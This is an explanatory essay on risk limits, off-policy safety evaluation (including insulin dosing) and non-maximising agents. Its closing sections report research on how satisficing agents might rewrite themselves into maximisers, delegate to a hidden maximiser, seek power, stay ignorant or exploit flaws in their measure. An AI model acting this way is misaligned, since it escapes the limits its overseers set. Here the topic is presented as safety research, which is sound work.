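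Methods that train directly on CVaR usually collect many runs and adjust the policy to improve the worst of them. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that, at a risk level of 10%, this discards 90% of the data, including successful runs the algorithm could learn from. The paper adds a second training signal based on VaR, which can use every run. In its tests, the combined method learned much more efficiently than training on CVaR alone and consistently outperformed other existing methods. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) deals with a broader family of standards, which give more weight to worse outcomes instead of counting only those past a single cut-off.

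### When the preferred choice changes during a trip

A sensible risk limit can lead to one choice at the start and a conflicting choice later. Suppose that in the roadblock example a clear road yields 200 instead of 10. Before departure, the worst half of cases are all those in which the road is blocked. In these cases the detour averages 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 and turning back gives 0, so the plan is to take the detour.

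The vehicle then meets a roadblock. If the owner applies the same standard again, it covers the worst half of the outcomes that are still possible. For the detour, that half contains four cases of −50 for every one of 100, an average of −20, so turning back is now the better choice. Both calculations are correct, and the vehicle has learned nothing unexpected about the detour. The choice changes because the cases with a clear road, which made up the better half of the original distribution, are no longer possible. This conflict between the earlier and later choices is called time inconsistency.

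One response is to commit to the original plan, which means ignoring a reassessment that the owner would otherwise trust. Another is to plan with a standard that the system reapplies at every step. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that only measures built in this way are time-consistent. These measures can be very conservative, as Chow and colleagues warn, because they allow for the worst outcomes at each step. If the steps are independent, only one run in a thousand falls into the worst tenth at three steps in a row, yet such runs can determine which plan the system chooses.

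Applying the same cap on failures to each leg of a journey is too lenient. If a supervisor approves each of ten legs against a limit of 2%, the risk over the whole journey can reach 18%. To keep the total at 2%, the supervisor has to track how much of that 2% the earlier legs have used. If the first leg carries a risk of 1.5%, only about 0.5% remains for the other nine.

### Planning to a standard and checking against it

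When the planner already uses the acceptance standard, meeting that standard is weaker evidence that the policy is safe. The planner and the check may share a faulty model, so the policy could pass because of the model's errors. They may also share an omission, such as the crashes that nobody counted in the drone study.

Comparing more policies also makes it more likely that one will do well by luck. Ruan and colleagues note that planning from a small sample tends to produce optimistic estimates and disappointing policies. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 policies, each with a true capture rate of 5%, and tests each in 149 separate runs. Each policy has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finishing its runs with no captures, but there is a 38% chance that at least one policy will do so. If the planner selects that policy because of its record, the record is worthless as evidence that the policy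 meets a 2% limit. Another 149 runs, not used in the selection, would almost certainly include a capture.

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, separate assessment from training. They run each finished policy 256 times and subtract a penalty for inconsistency from its average return. The user chooses the size of the penalty after training, so the learning algorithm can't exploit it. On simulated walking robots, policies with similar training could differ greatly in consistency. They also tried an algorithm that trains for consistency, but it used the standard deviation of the returns, while the evaluation used the median distance from the median.

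That measure, the median distance from the median, is a poor choice for detecting rare failures. Flageat and colleagues motivate their work with a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. Because most of its results are the excellent breakfast, the median distance from the median is zero. A robot that makes the same mediocre breakfast every day also scores zero. If the two have the same average, as in the example, the evaluation rates them equally whatever penalty the user chooses, even though it is kept separate from training.

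A policy planned with the exact acceptance limit as its cap will also tend to fail a properly run test. The best constrained policy for the two routes takes all the risk the cap allows, so its true capture rate is exactly 2%. It has only a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 149 runs without a capture. The owner can give the planner a stricter cap than the evaluator's. With a cap of 0.1%, the vehicle takes route B on one trip in a hundred, and its chance of passing rises to 86%. The average return falls from 4.2 to 4.01.

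## Automated insulin dosing: guarantees from limited data

People with type 1 diabetes don't produce enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so many of them inject it before meals. Too small a dose leaves blood sugar high, which damages health over the years. Too large a dose can lower it enough to cause confusion, coma or death. Software that adjusts the doses could help, but trying a new dosing policy on the patient to see how often it causes emergencies would be too dangerous. Simulated rollouts require a simulator that matches the patient, and there may be none that a doctor would trust. The evaluator does have a record of the doses given on past days under the old policy and the blood sugar that followed.

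Off-policy evaluation estimates the results of one policy from data collected under another. In 2011, Alexander Hans, Siegmund Duell and Steffen Udluft made an early attempt to have a system assess its own policy without executing it. They built an MDP from recorded data, showed that the value calculated from it could be misleading, and therefore also calculated that value's uncertainty. Later methods attach a guarantee to the estimate, and some return no policy when there is too little data.

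### Reweighting recorded days

The basic technique, importance weighting, counts a recorded day more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to choose that day's actions.

Suppose a patient eats two meals a day. At each meal, the old policy gives a full dose with probability 0.8 and a reduced dose with probability 0.2. The proposed policy gives either dose with probability 0.5. A full dose then has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a reduced dose has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A day's weight is the product of the weights of its two doses. The table applies these weights to 100 invented days.

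| Doses | Days | Days with low blood sugar | Weight per day | Weighted low days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, full | 64 | 16 | 0.39 | 6.25 |
| Full, reduced | 16 | 2 | 1.56 | 3.125 |
| Reduced, full | 16 | 2 | 1.56 | 3.125 |
| Reduced, reduced | 4 | 0 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | | 12.5 |

Blood sugar fell too low on 20% of days under the old policy. The estimate for the new policy, which the patient has never used, is 12.5%. The calculation requires knowing how likely the old policy was to choose each dose. It also requires that the old policy sometimes chose the doses the new one would choose. If the patient had always taken the full dose, the record would contain no days with a different dose to reweight.

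The weights multiply at every decision, so the estimate becomes unreliable on long tasks. In this example, the average of the squared weight is 0.5²/0.8 + 0.5²/0.2 = 1.5625 for one meal and 1.5625^n for n meals. As a rule of thumb, the evaluator needs that many times as much data as if the new policy had produced the record. The factor is about 2.4 for two meals and nearly 12,000 for 21 meals, which is a week at three meals a day.

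The estimate is also more likely to be too low than too high. The average weight is 1, but a typical week under the old policy, with 17 full doses and 4 reduced ones, has a weight of only about 0.013. Most of the weight belongs to unusual weeks that a short record probably doesn't contain. If those weeks are missing, the weighted count of harmful weeks comes out close to zero, and a dangerous policy looks safe. An evaluator therefore needs a confidence bound as well as an estimate.

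### An algorithm that can return no policy

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose algorithms that adopt a new policy only when the data support it. They call these algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of error δ. If a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns for data D, the designer must ensure that

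Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The usual design has four steps:

1. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to choose one candidate policy that promises a high return and seems likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the second part to compute a confidence bound on g for that candidate.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

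Because the data are split, the evidence for a policy comes from data that weren't used to choose it. The Seldonian test allows for the possibility that the data are misleading. A planner with a limit on risk, such as a constrained MDP, also restricts which policies can be chosen, but it takes the probabilities in its model as given.

Setting δ to 5% means that if many users each ran the algorithm on their own data, at most 5% of them would receive a policy that breaks the standard. The 5% is not a limit on the share of days a patient has low blood sugar, or on the chance that a returned policy breaks the standard. If every candidate breaks the standard, so does every policy the algorithm returns, even though it returns one for at most 5% of datasets. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would meet the guarantee, so users also need to know how often it finds a solution.

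The choice of confidence bound affects both safety and the amount of data required. Suppose the user accepts low blood sugar on at most 20% of days, δ is 5%, and the test uses 100 days without weighting. With Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known range, a policy passes only if 7 or fewer days have low blood sugar. With Student's t-test, which assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, it can pass with up to 14. But a policy with a true rate of exactly 20% would pass the t-test about 8% of the time, which exceeds δ, compared with about three times in 10,000 using Hoeffding's inequality. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions like the one behind the t-test. They used a quasi-Seldonian algorithm for insulin because it needs much less data.

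### The simulated patient

Philip Thomas, the paper's first author, described the standard for the insulin experiment to UMass Amherst as "don't make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia", or dangerously low blood sugar. The patient was one of the virtual adults in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The simulator supplied the record of past days and then let the researchers check what each new policy would do.

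The policy was a standard formula for the dose before a meal:

dose = (blood sugar − 108)/CF + carbohydrate/CR

Blood sugar is in milligrams per decilitre, carbohydrate in grams, and CF and CR are settings that differ from person to person. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate at a blood sugar of 180, CR = 10 and CF = 12.5 give 11.8 units of insulin, while CR = 8.5 and CF = 10 give 14.3 units. For this simulated patient, the first pair of settings was close to the best possible and the second caused frequent hypoglycaemia.

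The researchers assumed that a doctor had specified a range for each setting, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and that the patient used a random pair from those ranges each day. The algorithm could narrow the ranges to any of 27 preset candidates, each covering a quarter of the original area. It penalised low blood sugar by the square of its distance below 108 at every minute of the day, so one minute at 50 counted about as much as ten minutes at 90. A candidate met the standard if its average penalty was no higher than that of the original ranges. The researchers set δ to 5%. A separate reward penalised both high and low blood sugar, with low readings counting double.

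Because there were only 27 candidates, Thomas and colleagues tested them all on the same record instead of splitting the data. They divided δ among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the original policy, so each bound had at most about a 0.18% chance of failing.

The patient's settings stayed the same all day, so each day needed only one weight, however many meals it contained. Each candidate covered a quarter of the range, so days inside that quarter had equal weights and all other days had zero weight. Apart from one refinement, the estimate for a candidate is therefore the average over the recorded days inside its quarter. A month of data provides seven or eight such days. With eight, the candidate's average must beat the original policy's bound by about 4.3 standard errors.

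The refinement was a second model of the patient. It was useless for choosing a policy, because the settings that scored best in it would cause frequent hypoglycaemia in the target patient. But it could still predict part of the variation from day to day, which left less to estimate from the data. An error in such a model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

Thomas and colleagues compared the algorithm with a version that had no safety test and always returned the candidate with the highest estimated reward. They ran both 200 times and varied the amount of data.

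| | With the safety test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that increased low blood sugar | None | Often with little data; about 5% or less from roughly 75 days |
| New policy returned | Sometimes from about 30 days; always from about 180 | Always |

The researchers plotted the harm rates for the untested version instead of listing them. That version increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar, because the candidate that looked best on little data was often not the best. The original ranges left the patient's blood sugar below 70 for about 1% of the day, or 15 minutes, and every change the tested version made reduced that time. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), reported that 3 to 6 months of data were needed, while the published version reported 1 to 5 months.

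There were no harmful changes in 200 runs, which supports an upper bound of about 1.5% on their probability, well within the 5% allowed. The advantage over the untested version came mostly in the first 75 days, because after that the untested version was also within the limit. But someone treating a real patient couldn't know that 75 days was enough, whereas the test detects when the data are sufficient.

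The researchers repeated the experiment on all ten simulated adults, with 32 runs for each patient and standard, and reported harm rates well below 5% in every case. However, even if none of the 32 runs for a single patient caused harm, they would only support an upper limit of about 9% on that patient's harm rate.

### What the insulin standard permits

The standard compares the new policy with the old one, so it doesn't establish that either is acceptable. If the doctor's original settings are dangerous, a policy that is nearly as dangerous can pass. An owner with an absolute limit would need to write it into g.

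The standard also covers only low blood sugar. Both versions of the algorithm increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the tested version returned "No Solution Found" in every run. They checked all 27 candidates and found that each would either break the new standard or lower the reward, so "No Solution Found" was the correct result.

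The delivery truck can stay at the depot, but the patient still has to eat and take insulin, so declining a new policy leaves the old one in force, with whatever risk it carries. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, treats abstaining as an action with its own downside and suggests that the system could pass the decision to a person. He distinguishes abstaining from a "safe" action, which performs less well than the best choice but guarantees a minimum result in any situation consistent with the observations.

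If a new policy caused a severe low twice a year, eight recorded days would probably include none, and the t-test would underestimate both the average harm and its variability. Thomas and colleagues also tried a standard based on the time spent below 70. It needed more data, probably because fewer readings counted towards it.

The 5% applies each time the algorithm runs, so the risk accumulates over repeated runs. A clinic that ran the algorithm every month could keep the total risk for the year at 5% by setting δ at about 0.4%, but the algorithm would then decline more often.

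### Bounds on the whole distribution

A test of one average leaves out most of the outcome distribution. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the probability that the new policy's return will be at or below any value v. Their estimate is

F(v) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ, summed over recorded runs with a return of v or less

where wᵢ is the importance weight of run i. This is the calculation in the two-meal table, repeated for every possible threshold.

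To turn the estimate into a guarantee, Chandak and colleagues compute confidence intervals for F at several values of v and split δ among them. Between those values, they bound F using the fact that it never decreases as v increases. Suppose the probability of a return of −50 or worse lies between 2% and 8%, and the probability of −20 or worse lies between 10% and 25%. The probability of −30 or worse must then lie between 2% and 25%. Together, these limits form a band that contains the entire true curve with probability at least 1 − δ.

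The evaluator can then calculate bounds on the mean, the median, CVaR or the chance of missing a threshold from the least favourable curve in the band. All these bounds hold at once, so an evaluator can check several standards, or choose a threshold after seeing the results, without raising the overall error probability above δ. If each standard were tested separately, every test would need a stricter bound as more standards were added.

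Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes simulator, a recommendation system and a grid world. The bounds on the average were often nearly as tight as those from a method designed only for averages. Bounds on CVaR and the variance, which depend heavily on rare outcomes, needed more data. The distribution curves they plot used about 95,000 recorded runs, which would be about 260 years of treatment if each run were one day. Resampling gives much tighter bounds from less data, but those bounds are approximate and their failure rate may exceed δ.

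The method still multiplies the weights from every step of a run, so its variance grows exponentially with the length of the task. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) instead builds the distribution backwards from the end of the task, applying the weight for one action at each step. This requires the recorded state to include everything that affects what happens next. A blood sugar reading alone would not be enough, because insulin from an earlier injection may still be working.

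### The probability of reaching a target

Conformal prediction can use the past runs of a policy already in use to check forecasts about the next run, by comparing ranks. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the basic rule. If N past scores and one new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is no larger than the k-th smallest past score with probability k/(N + 1). With 99 past runs, the next one has a 5% chance of scoring at or below the fifth lowest. The rule doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

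Guyer and Dietterich (2022), in *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, use this idea to estimate the probability that a run will end with a total reward in the user's target range. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the policy many times and divide the runs into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train a model on the first set to predict the distribution of the final total from the current state.
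3. For each calibration run, record the probability that the model gave to a total no higher than the one that occurred.
4. In a new run, use the model to predict the probability of ending below each end of the target range.
5. Replace each of these two probabilities with the share of calibration runs whose recorded probability was lower, plus a small correction, and subtract one share from the other.

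Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of ending below the target range and a 90% chance of ending below the range's upper limit, so the predicted chance of success is 80%. If 20 of 99 calibration runs have a recorded probability below 0.10, and 85 have one below 0.90, the corrected figures are 20.5% and 85.5%, and the corrected chance of success is 65%. A system that repeats steps 4 and 5 during the run can alert its user when the chance of success drops below an agreed level, such as 99%.

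Guyer and Dietterich tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, a team of units in the strategy game StarCraft 2 advances on an enemy that may receive reinforcements. In the other, a manager with a limited budget removes tamarisk, an invasive tree, from a river network. For each task, they recorded 10,000 runs of a fixed policy and used 2,500 for training, 2,500 for calibration and 5,000 for testing.

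| | StarCraft 2 | Tamarisk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of totals inside intervals meant to contain 80% | 80.3% | 79.9% |
| Average gap between predicted and observed success rates | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |

The forecasts were accurate on average, but they were tested on a target range that 80% of runs reached. This is weak evidence for a user who needs a 99% success rate, where an error of 1.3 percentage points could more than double the failure rate. Forecasts can also be accurate on average without being informative. As Simeone points out, a forecaster who ignores the current state and always predicts the overall rate is perfectly calibrated. Guyer and Dietterich's forecasts did separate successes from failures, moving towards 0 or 1 near the end of many runs. They didn't compare their method with the uncorrected model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

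The formal guarantee holds only on average over all calibration sets and all new runs, and Guyer and Dietterich say that it doesn't apply to any particular state or target range. Coverage of 90% overall could mean 95% on four days in five and 70% on the fifth, which might be when the patient exercises. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports that conformal failure predictors met their error limit on average across calibration sets, but many of those built from a single dataset did not. An evaluator who has only one dataset may prefer a bound that holds for most datasets individually, such as the one the Seldonian test provides.

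The method also can't approve a policy before its first use, because the calibration runs must come from that policy. It could monitor an insulin dosing policy that the patient already follows, but the evaluator would still need off-policy evaluation to decide whether to adopt a new one.

### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that the future resembles the data. In the insulin simulation, the patient's meals varied at random in the same way before and after the policy changed. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation left out physical activity, which can strongly affect blood sugar. If the patient took up running after the test, the 5% limit would no longer be guaranteed, however many days of data had been recorded.

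| Method | What it assumes besides unchanged conditions |
|---|---|
| Seldonian test for insulin | Enough variety in past settings; averages that are roughly normally distributed |
| Bounds on the whole distribution | Known probabilities for past actions; every action of the new policy sufficiently likely under the old one |
| Conformal forecast | Past runs of the same policy, exchangeable with the next run |

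Chandak and colleagues offer two ways to relax the assumption. For a sudden change, the user specifies the largest amount ε by which any cumulative probability could shift, and the method widens the band by that amount. If the data support an upper limit of 3% on the chance of a dangerously low return, and ε is 5 percentage points, the new limit is 8%. The calculation is sound, but the user can't determine ε from data collected before the change. If ε is larger than 2 percentage points, the method can never give a limit as low as 2%, even if the user needs one.

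For gradual change, the method fits a trend to past data and extends it. In the recommendation task, users' interests drifted over 1,000 episodes. Bounds that ignored the drift failed to contain the true distribution for the next episode. The adjusted bounds were more accurate, but they were wider and only approximate. The trend would not reflect a sudden change, such as the start of an illness.

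Much recent work still assumes that conditions will not change. The guarantee in the 2025 study of robot safety depends on the assumption that the examples come independently from one distribution. Simeone also assumes, in his 2026 notes, that the data come from the environment in which the system will act. For limited data, he recommends considering a set of plausible distributions and choosing the action with the best result under the least favourable one. A larger set could also cover some changed conditions, but as with ε, someone would have to decide how large a change to allow for.

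## Agents given an acceptable range instead of a quantity to maximise

The constrained planner and the insulin algorithm both look for the highest-reward policy that stays within a limit. Some researchers propose making the acceptable range the goal instead of maximising reward. An agent built this way has no reason to prefer an average return of 5 to one of 4.5 if both are in the range.

### Satisficing

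The idea goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who wrote in the 1950s about decision-makers who "satisfice". A satisficer sets an aspiration level and accepts an option that meets it, instead of searching for the best one. A dispatcher who wants an average return of at least 4 would examine routes one at a time and send the truck down the first one that met this level.

One reason to satisfice is that searching takes time. Hansson and Mayer (2013), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, point out that a program that guarantees the shortest route must find it and then verify that no shorter one exists, which typically takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They compare choosing a search program to a general choosing between a colonel who promises a brilliant plan in three days and one who can produce a riskier plan in three hours. If time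 matters enough, the general should choose the faster colonel.

On this view, satisficing is a form of maximisation that accounts for the resources used in searching, so a faster computer would weaken the case for it. The safety argument for satisficing instead gets stronger as the search improves, because maximisation becomes more dangerous. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

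Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans. All but one are harmless and score 5. The other does serious damage but scores 100 because it exploits a mistake in the measure. A maximiser that examines every plan always chooses the damaging one, though a weaker maximiser might never find it. An agent that picks at random among plans scoring at least 5 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it. Random choice protects the owner only if damaging plans are rare among the plans that score at least 5.

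### How the agent stays within its range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm for agents whose goals are ranges. It comes from SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The task is an MDP in which, instead of a reward, the user chooses several criteria, such as the number of apples bought and the money spent. A higher value on a criterion is not necessarily better.

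The user then specifies an aspiration set, the set of acceptable combinations of average totals. It must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. For example, the user might accept a total of ten apples and oranges, in any proportion, for at most one euro each.

The method is easiest to follow with one criterion and a single target value. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) uses the example of a household robot that shops for apples. The robot can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which gets there before closing time in two cases out of three. At the market it buys either three apples or six. For each action, the robot calculates the lowest and highest average number of apples it could still bring home.

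| Action | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If the target is an average of 2.5 apples, the robot can either walk and buy three apples with probability 5/6, staying at home otherwise, or take public transport every time. The target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so a robot that reaches the market by public transport adopts a new target a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It meets this target by buying three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market in two-thirds of cases, the overall average is again 2.5.

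Both plans meet the target exactly on average, but the household gets no apples on one day in six if the robot walks and on one day in three if it takes public transport. The algorithm offsets bad luck in some possible runs with good luck in others, and doesn't make up for bad luck within a single run.

With several criteria, ranges become regions in several dimensions, and the algorithm works as follows:

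1. Before the task starts, the planner finds a set of reference policies, one more than the number of criteria, whose average totals surround an acceptable point. With two criteria, these totals are the corners of a triangle, and mixtures of the reference policies can achieve every point inside it.
2. In each state, the agent picks one candidate action by any rule the designer likes. It also picks one candidate for each reference policy, chosen to move the expected totals towards that policy's totals.
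3. For each candidate, the agent shifts the aspiration set, and shrinks it if necessary, until it fits inside the region that the agent can still reach after that action.
4. The agent calculates probabilities for the candidates so that the average of the shifted sets lies inside the current aspiration set. Among the probabilities that achieve this, it uses those that make the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
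5. The agent draws an action at random with these probabilities, observes the next state, and fits the aspiration set to what it can reach from there. It repeats the process from step 2 until the task ends.

### The guarantee, the cost and the experiments

If the model is correct and the original aspiration set is achievable, the policy's average totals will lie inside that set. The proof assumes that the agent never returns to an earlier state. A designer can ensure this by including the time in the state, if the task has a fixed end.

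The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions. After that, the time needed for each decision grows in proportion to the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of states. For the simplest shapes of aspiration set, the time grows at most with the fourth power of the number of criteria, so doubling the number of criteria could make it up to 16 times as long.

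Dima and colleagues describe the amount of computation as polynomial in the number of criteria, but their formula also includes the number of corners of the aspiration set. A natural standard is to set separate lower and upper limits on every criterion. The aspiration set is then a box, with 8 corners for three criteria and 1,024 for ten, so the bound on computation grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

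The published experiments provide little evidence about safety. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long the search for reference policies takes, so they measured it on random tasks with ten steps, two actions per state and two possible results per action. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of criteria from one to eight. With d criteria, the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average, so fewer than 17 for eight criteria. They also show one run of an agent on a grid of 25 squares with two criteria, in which the final totals fell within the aspiration set. A single run can't test a guarantee about averages, and neither experiment compares the agent's side effects with those of a maximiser.

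### What a range for the average permits

For the two delivery routes, an aspiration of 4.2 to 4.6 for average return allows the vehicle to take route B, the gang-prone one, on 20% to 60% of trips. Captures then occur on 2% to 6% of all trips, so nearly every policy that meets the aspiration breaks the owner's 2% limit.

The rule that favours the freely chosen action also pushes the vehicle to the ends of that range. The example has too few actions for the full algorithm, but the mixing rule is easy to apply by hand. If the free candidate is route B, its highest permitted probability is 60%. If it is route A, the maximum is 80%, which leaves 20% for B. A vehicle that tosses a coin to pick the free candidate has a capture rate of 4%.

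Making capture a criterion fixes this, because the aspiration set can then cap its probability, as a constrained MDP does. Dima and colleagues describe this option for any list of desired and undesired events. Under a 2% cap, the highest possible average return is still 4.2. If the owner also requires an average return of at least 4.3, no policy qualifies, and the planner can detect this before the vehicle leaves. The cap doesn't protect against harms that nobody listed, such as the crashes missing from the drone's assessment.

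Even when the acceptable range for the expected outcome is a single value, it can permit disasters. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer imagine an agent that must restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial value. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the expected temperature exactly right. Their algorithm is meant to use intermediate actions instead, but it could guarantee the right average without them.

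Dima and colleagues therefore suggest using the free choice of action to make the agent more cautious. It could favour actions that keep the variance of the totals low, or that resemble a default policy learned from people. It could also avoid states with a high "disordering potential", which is the greatest unpredictability that the agent could cause from that state. They calculate this quantity H backwards from the end of the task:

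H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s, a)), summed over the available actions a

H(s, a) is the disordering potential after action a, including any randomness in the environment. In an environment without randomness, H(s) is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still open to the agent. For example, a robot with two choices at each of its three remaining steps has a disordering potential of log 8. Dima and colleagues advise making actions more likely when they do better on these measures, but not minimising any measure outright, since that would bring back extreme behaviour. Their experiments did not test this approach, so how well it works is an open question.

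### Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program may well turn itself into a maximiser. With the same options, a maximiser's expected utility is never lower than a satisficer's, so if a satisficer has a strategy that meets its target, a maximiser would meet the target too. Becoming a maximiser may also be simpler than working out a complicated strategy. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers, unless the design rules out every way of making this change.

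The argument shows only that a satisficer may become a maximiser. A satisficer that already expects to meet its target gains nothing by changing. But BruceyB, a reader of the post, constructed a game show in which a satisficer does gain. A contestant with a target of 9 paperclips tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or decline them and receive 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for 10 and so expects 9, which means she can raise her expectation to the target by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

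One reply is that she could choose a complete strategy in advance and commit to declining the 9 paperclips. She would not have to rewrite herself, but in this game she would behave exactly as a maximiser does.

Another reply is to apply the target to the result instead of the average, counting anything above 9 as 9. Both strategies then have an average value of 8.5, and the incentive to change disappears. An agent with this cap also rejects some absurd gambles. A 1 in 10^100 chance of getting 10^101 paperclips has an average of 10, which satisfies a target of 9 for the average, although the agent will almost certainly get nothing. Armstrong objects that an agent with a capped utility is still a maximiser, and might count its paperclips obsessively to become slightly more certain that it has enough.

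An upper limit is a more direct defence. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which keeps its expected utility between two values. If the game-show contestant had to keep her average between 8.4 and 8.6, she could take the 9 paperclips and stay within the range, but maximising would exceed it. Dima and colleagues' aspiration sets extend this idea to several criteria.

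An agent given an acceptable range can have circular preferences. In Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), an agent has three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, and must keep the average value of its choices between 4 and 6. One action is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. It can meet the range by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, for an average of 5. No consistent ranking of the three actions meets the range, so a maximiser of any fixed utility function would fail.

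Armstrong also identifies a serious weakness. An agent can follow an extreme policy part of the time and a deliberately inefficient one the rest of the time. Dima and colleagues' algorithm can do the same, because with one criterion it mixes the freely chosen action with another that brings the average back into range. If the freely chosen action is extreme, the agent will sometimes take it, so much of the agent's safety depends on the untested rules for making that choice.

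A range for an expected value can also give an agent a reason to stay ignorant. The discussion under Armstrong's post describes an agent that must keep its belief in some claim between 40% and 60%. If a video would settle whether the claim is true, the agent does better not to watch it. Dima and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent observes every state and that its model stays fixed. If an agent learns as it works, its designer would need to prevent it from meeting its aspiration by choosing what it finds out.

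An upper limit does not stop the agent from using a separate maximiser, as long as the expected totals stay in range. An aspiration may also be ambitious enough to reward gathering resources, and Turner's *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power* (2021) raises this concern about satisficers. The disordering potential is partly a response to this concern, since it discourages the agent from entering states from which it could do a great deal.

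### Sampling from trusted behaviour

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different kind of non-maximiser, the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions people usually take, weighted by frequency. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to the original weights.

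This procedure makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

average c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average c under the base distribution

A quantilizer that uses the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times as much harm on average as the trusted behaviour. This limit covers harms the designer didn't think to list, so if people almost never cause a certain kind of harm, the quantilizer will also cause it rarely. An aspiration set doesn't guarantee this.

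Suppose human drivers take route B on 10% of their trips, so 1% of their trips end in capture. A quantilizer ranks B first because it has the higher average return.

| Policy | Trips on route B | Average return | Captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10% | 4.1 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, top half | 20% | 4.2 | 2% |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 100% | 5 | 10% |

In both cases the capture rate equals the bound, at two and ten times the drivers' rate. With q at one half, the quantilizer takes route B as often as the best policy under a 2% cap on captures, although it was given no information about them. But the owner has to know the drivers' capture rate to choose q. If that rate is actually 2% instead of 1%, the bound with q at one half becomes 4%.

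According to Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019), the bound assumes that an action's unmeasured effects are never beneficial and that their average under the base distribution is small. If two equally common actions have unmeasured effects of +1,000 and −1,000, their average is zero and the trusted behaviour looks harmless, but a quantilizer may keep the damaging action and discard the beneficial one. Carey shows that when unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily large in either direction, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. If the possible loss from any action is limited, imitation or plain maximisation may be better than quantilization.

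Repeated decisions cause another problem, which MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, each of which people take 1% of the time. People cause it once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% at every step can take each action 10% of the time and so cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts, which is 1,000 times as often as people do, rather than ten times. Applying the rule once to complete plans would restore the tenfold bound, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the task.

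Quantilizers are better protected than satisficers against the danger of delegating to a maximiser. MIRI notes that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would hand a task to a maximiser once in a million decisions, a quantilizer choosing from the top 10% of actions would do so at most once in 100,000. The protection is weaker if people routinely delegate to maximisers, because the base distribution then includes delegation as a normal action.

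### Attempts to build such agents

Most of this research remains theoretical. Carey wrote in 2019 that it was unclear whether quantilizers would be useful for realistic tasks and that experiments were needed to find out. As of its last edit in December 2024, *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, still described them as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

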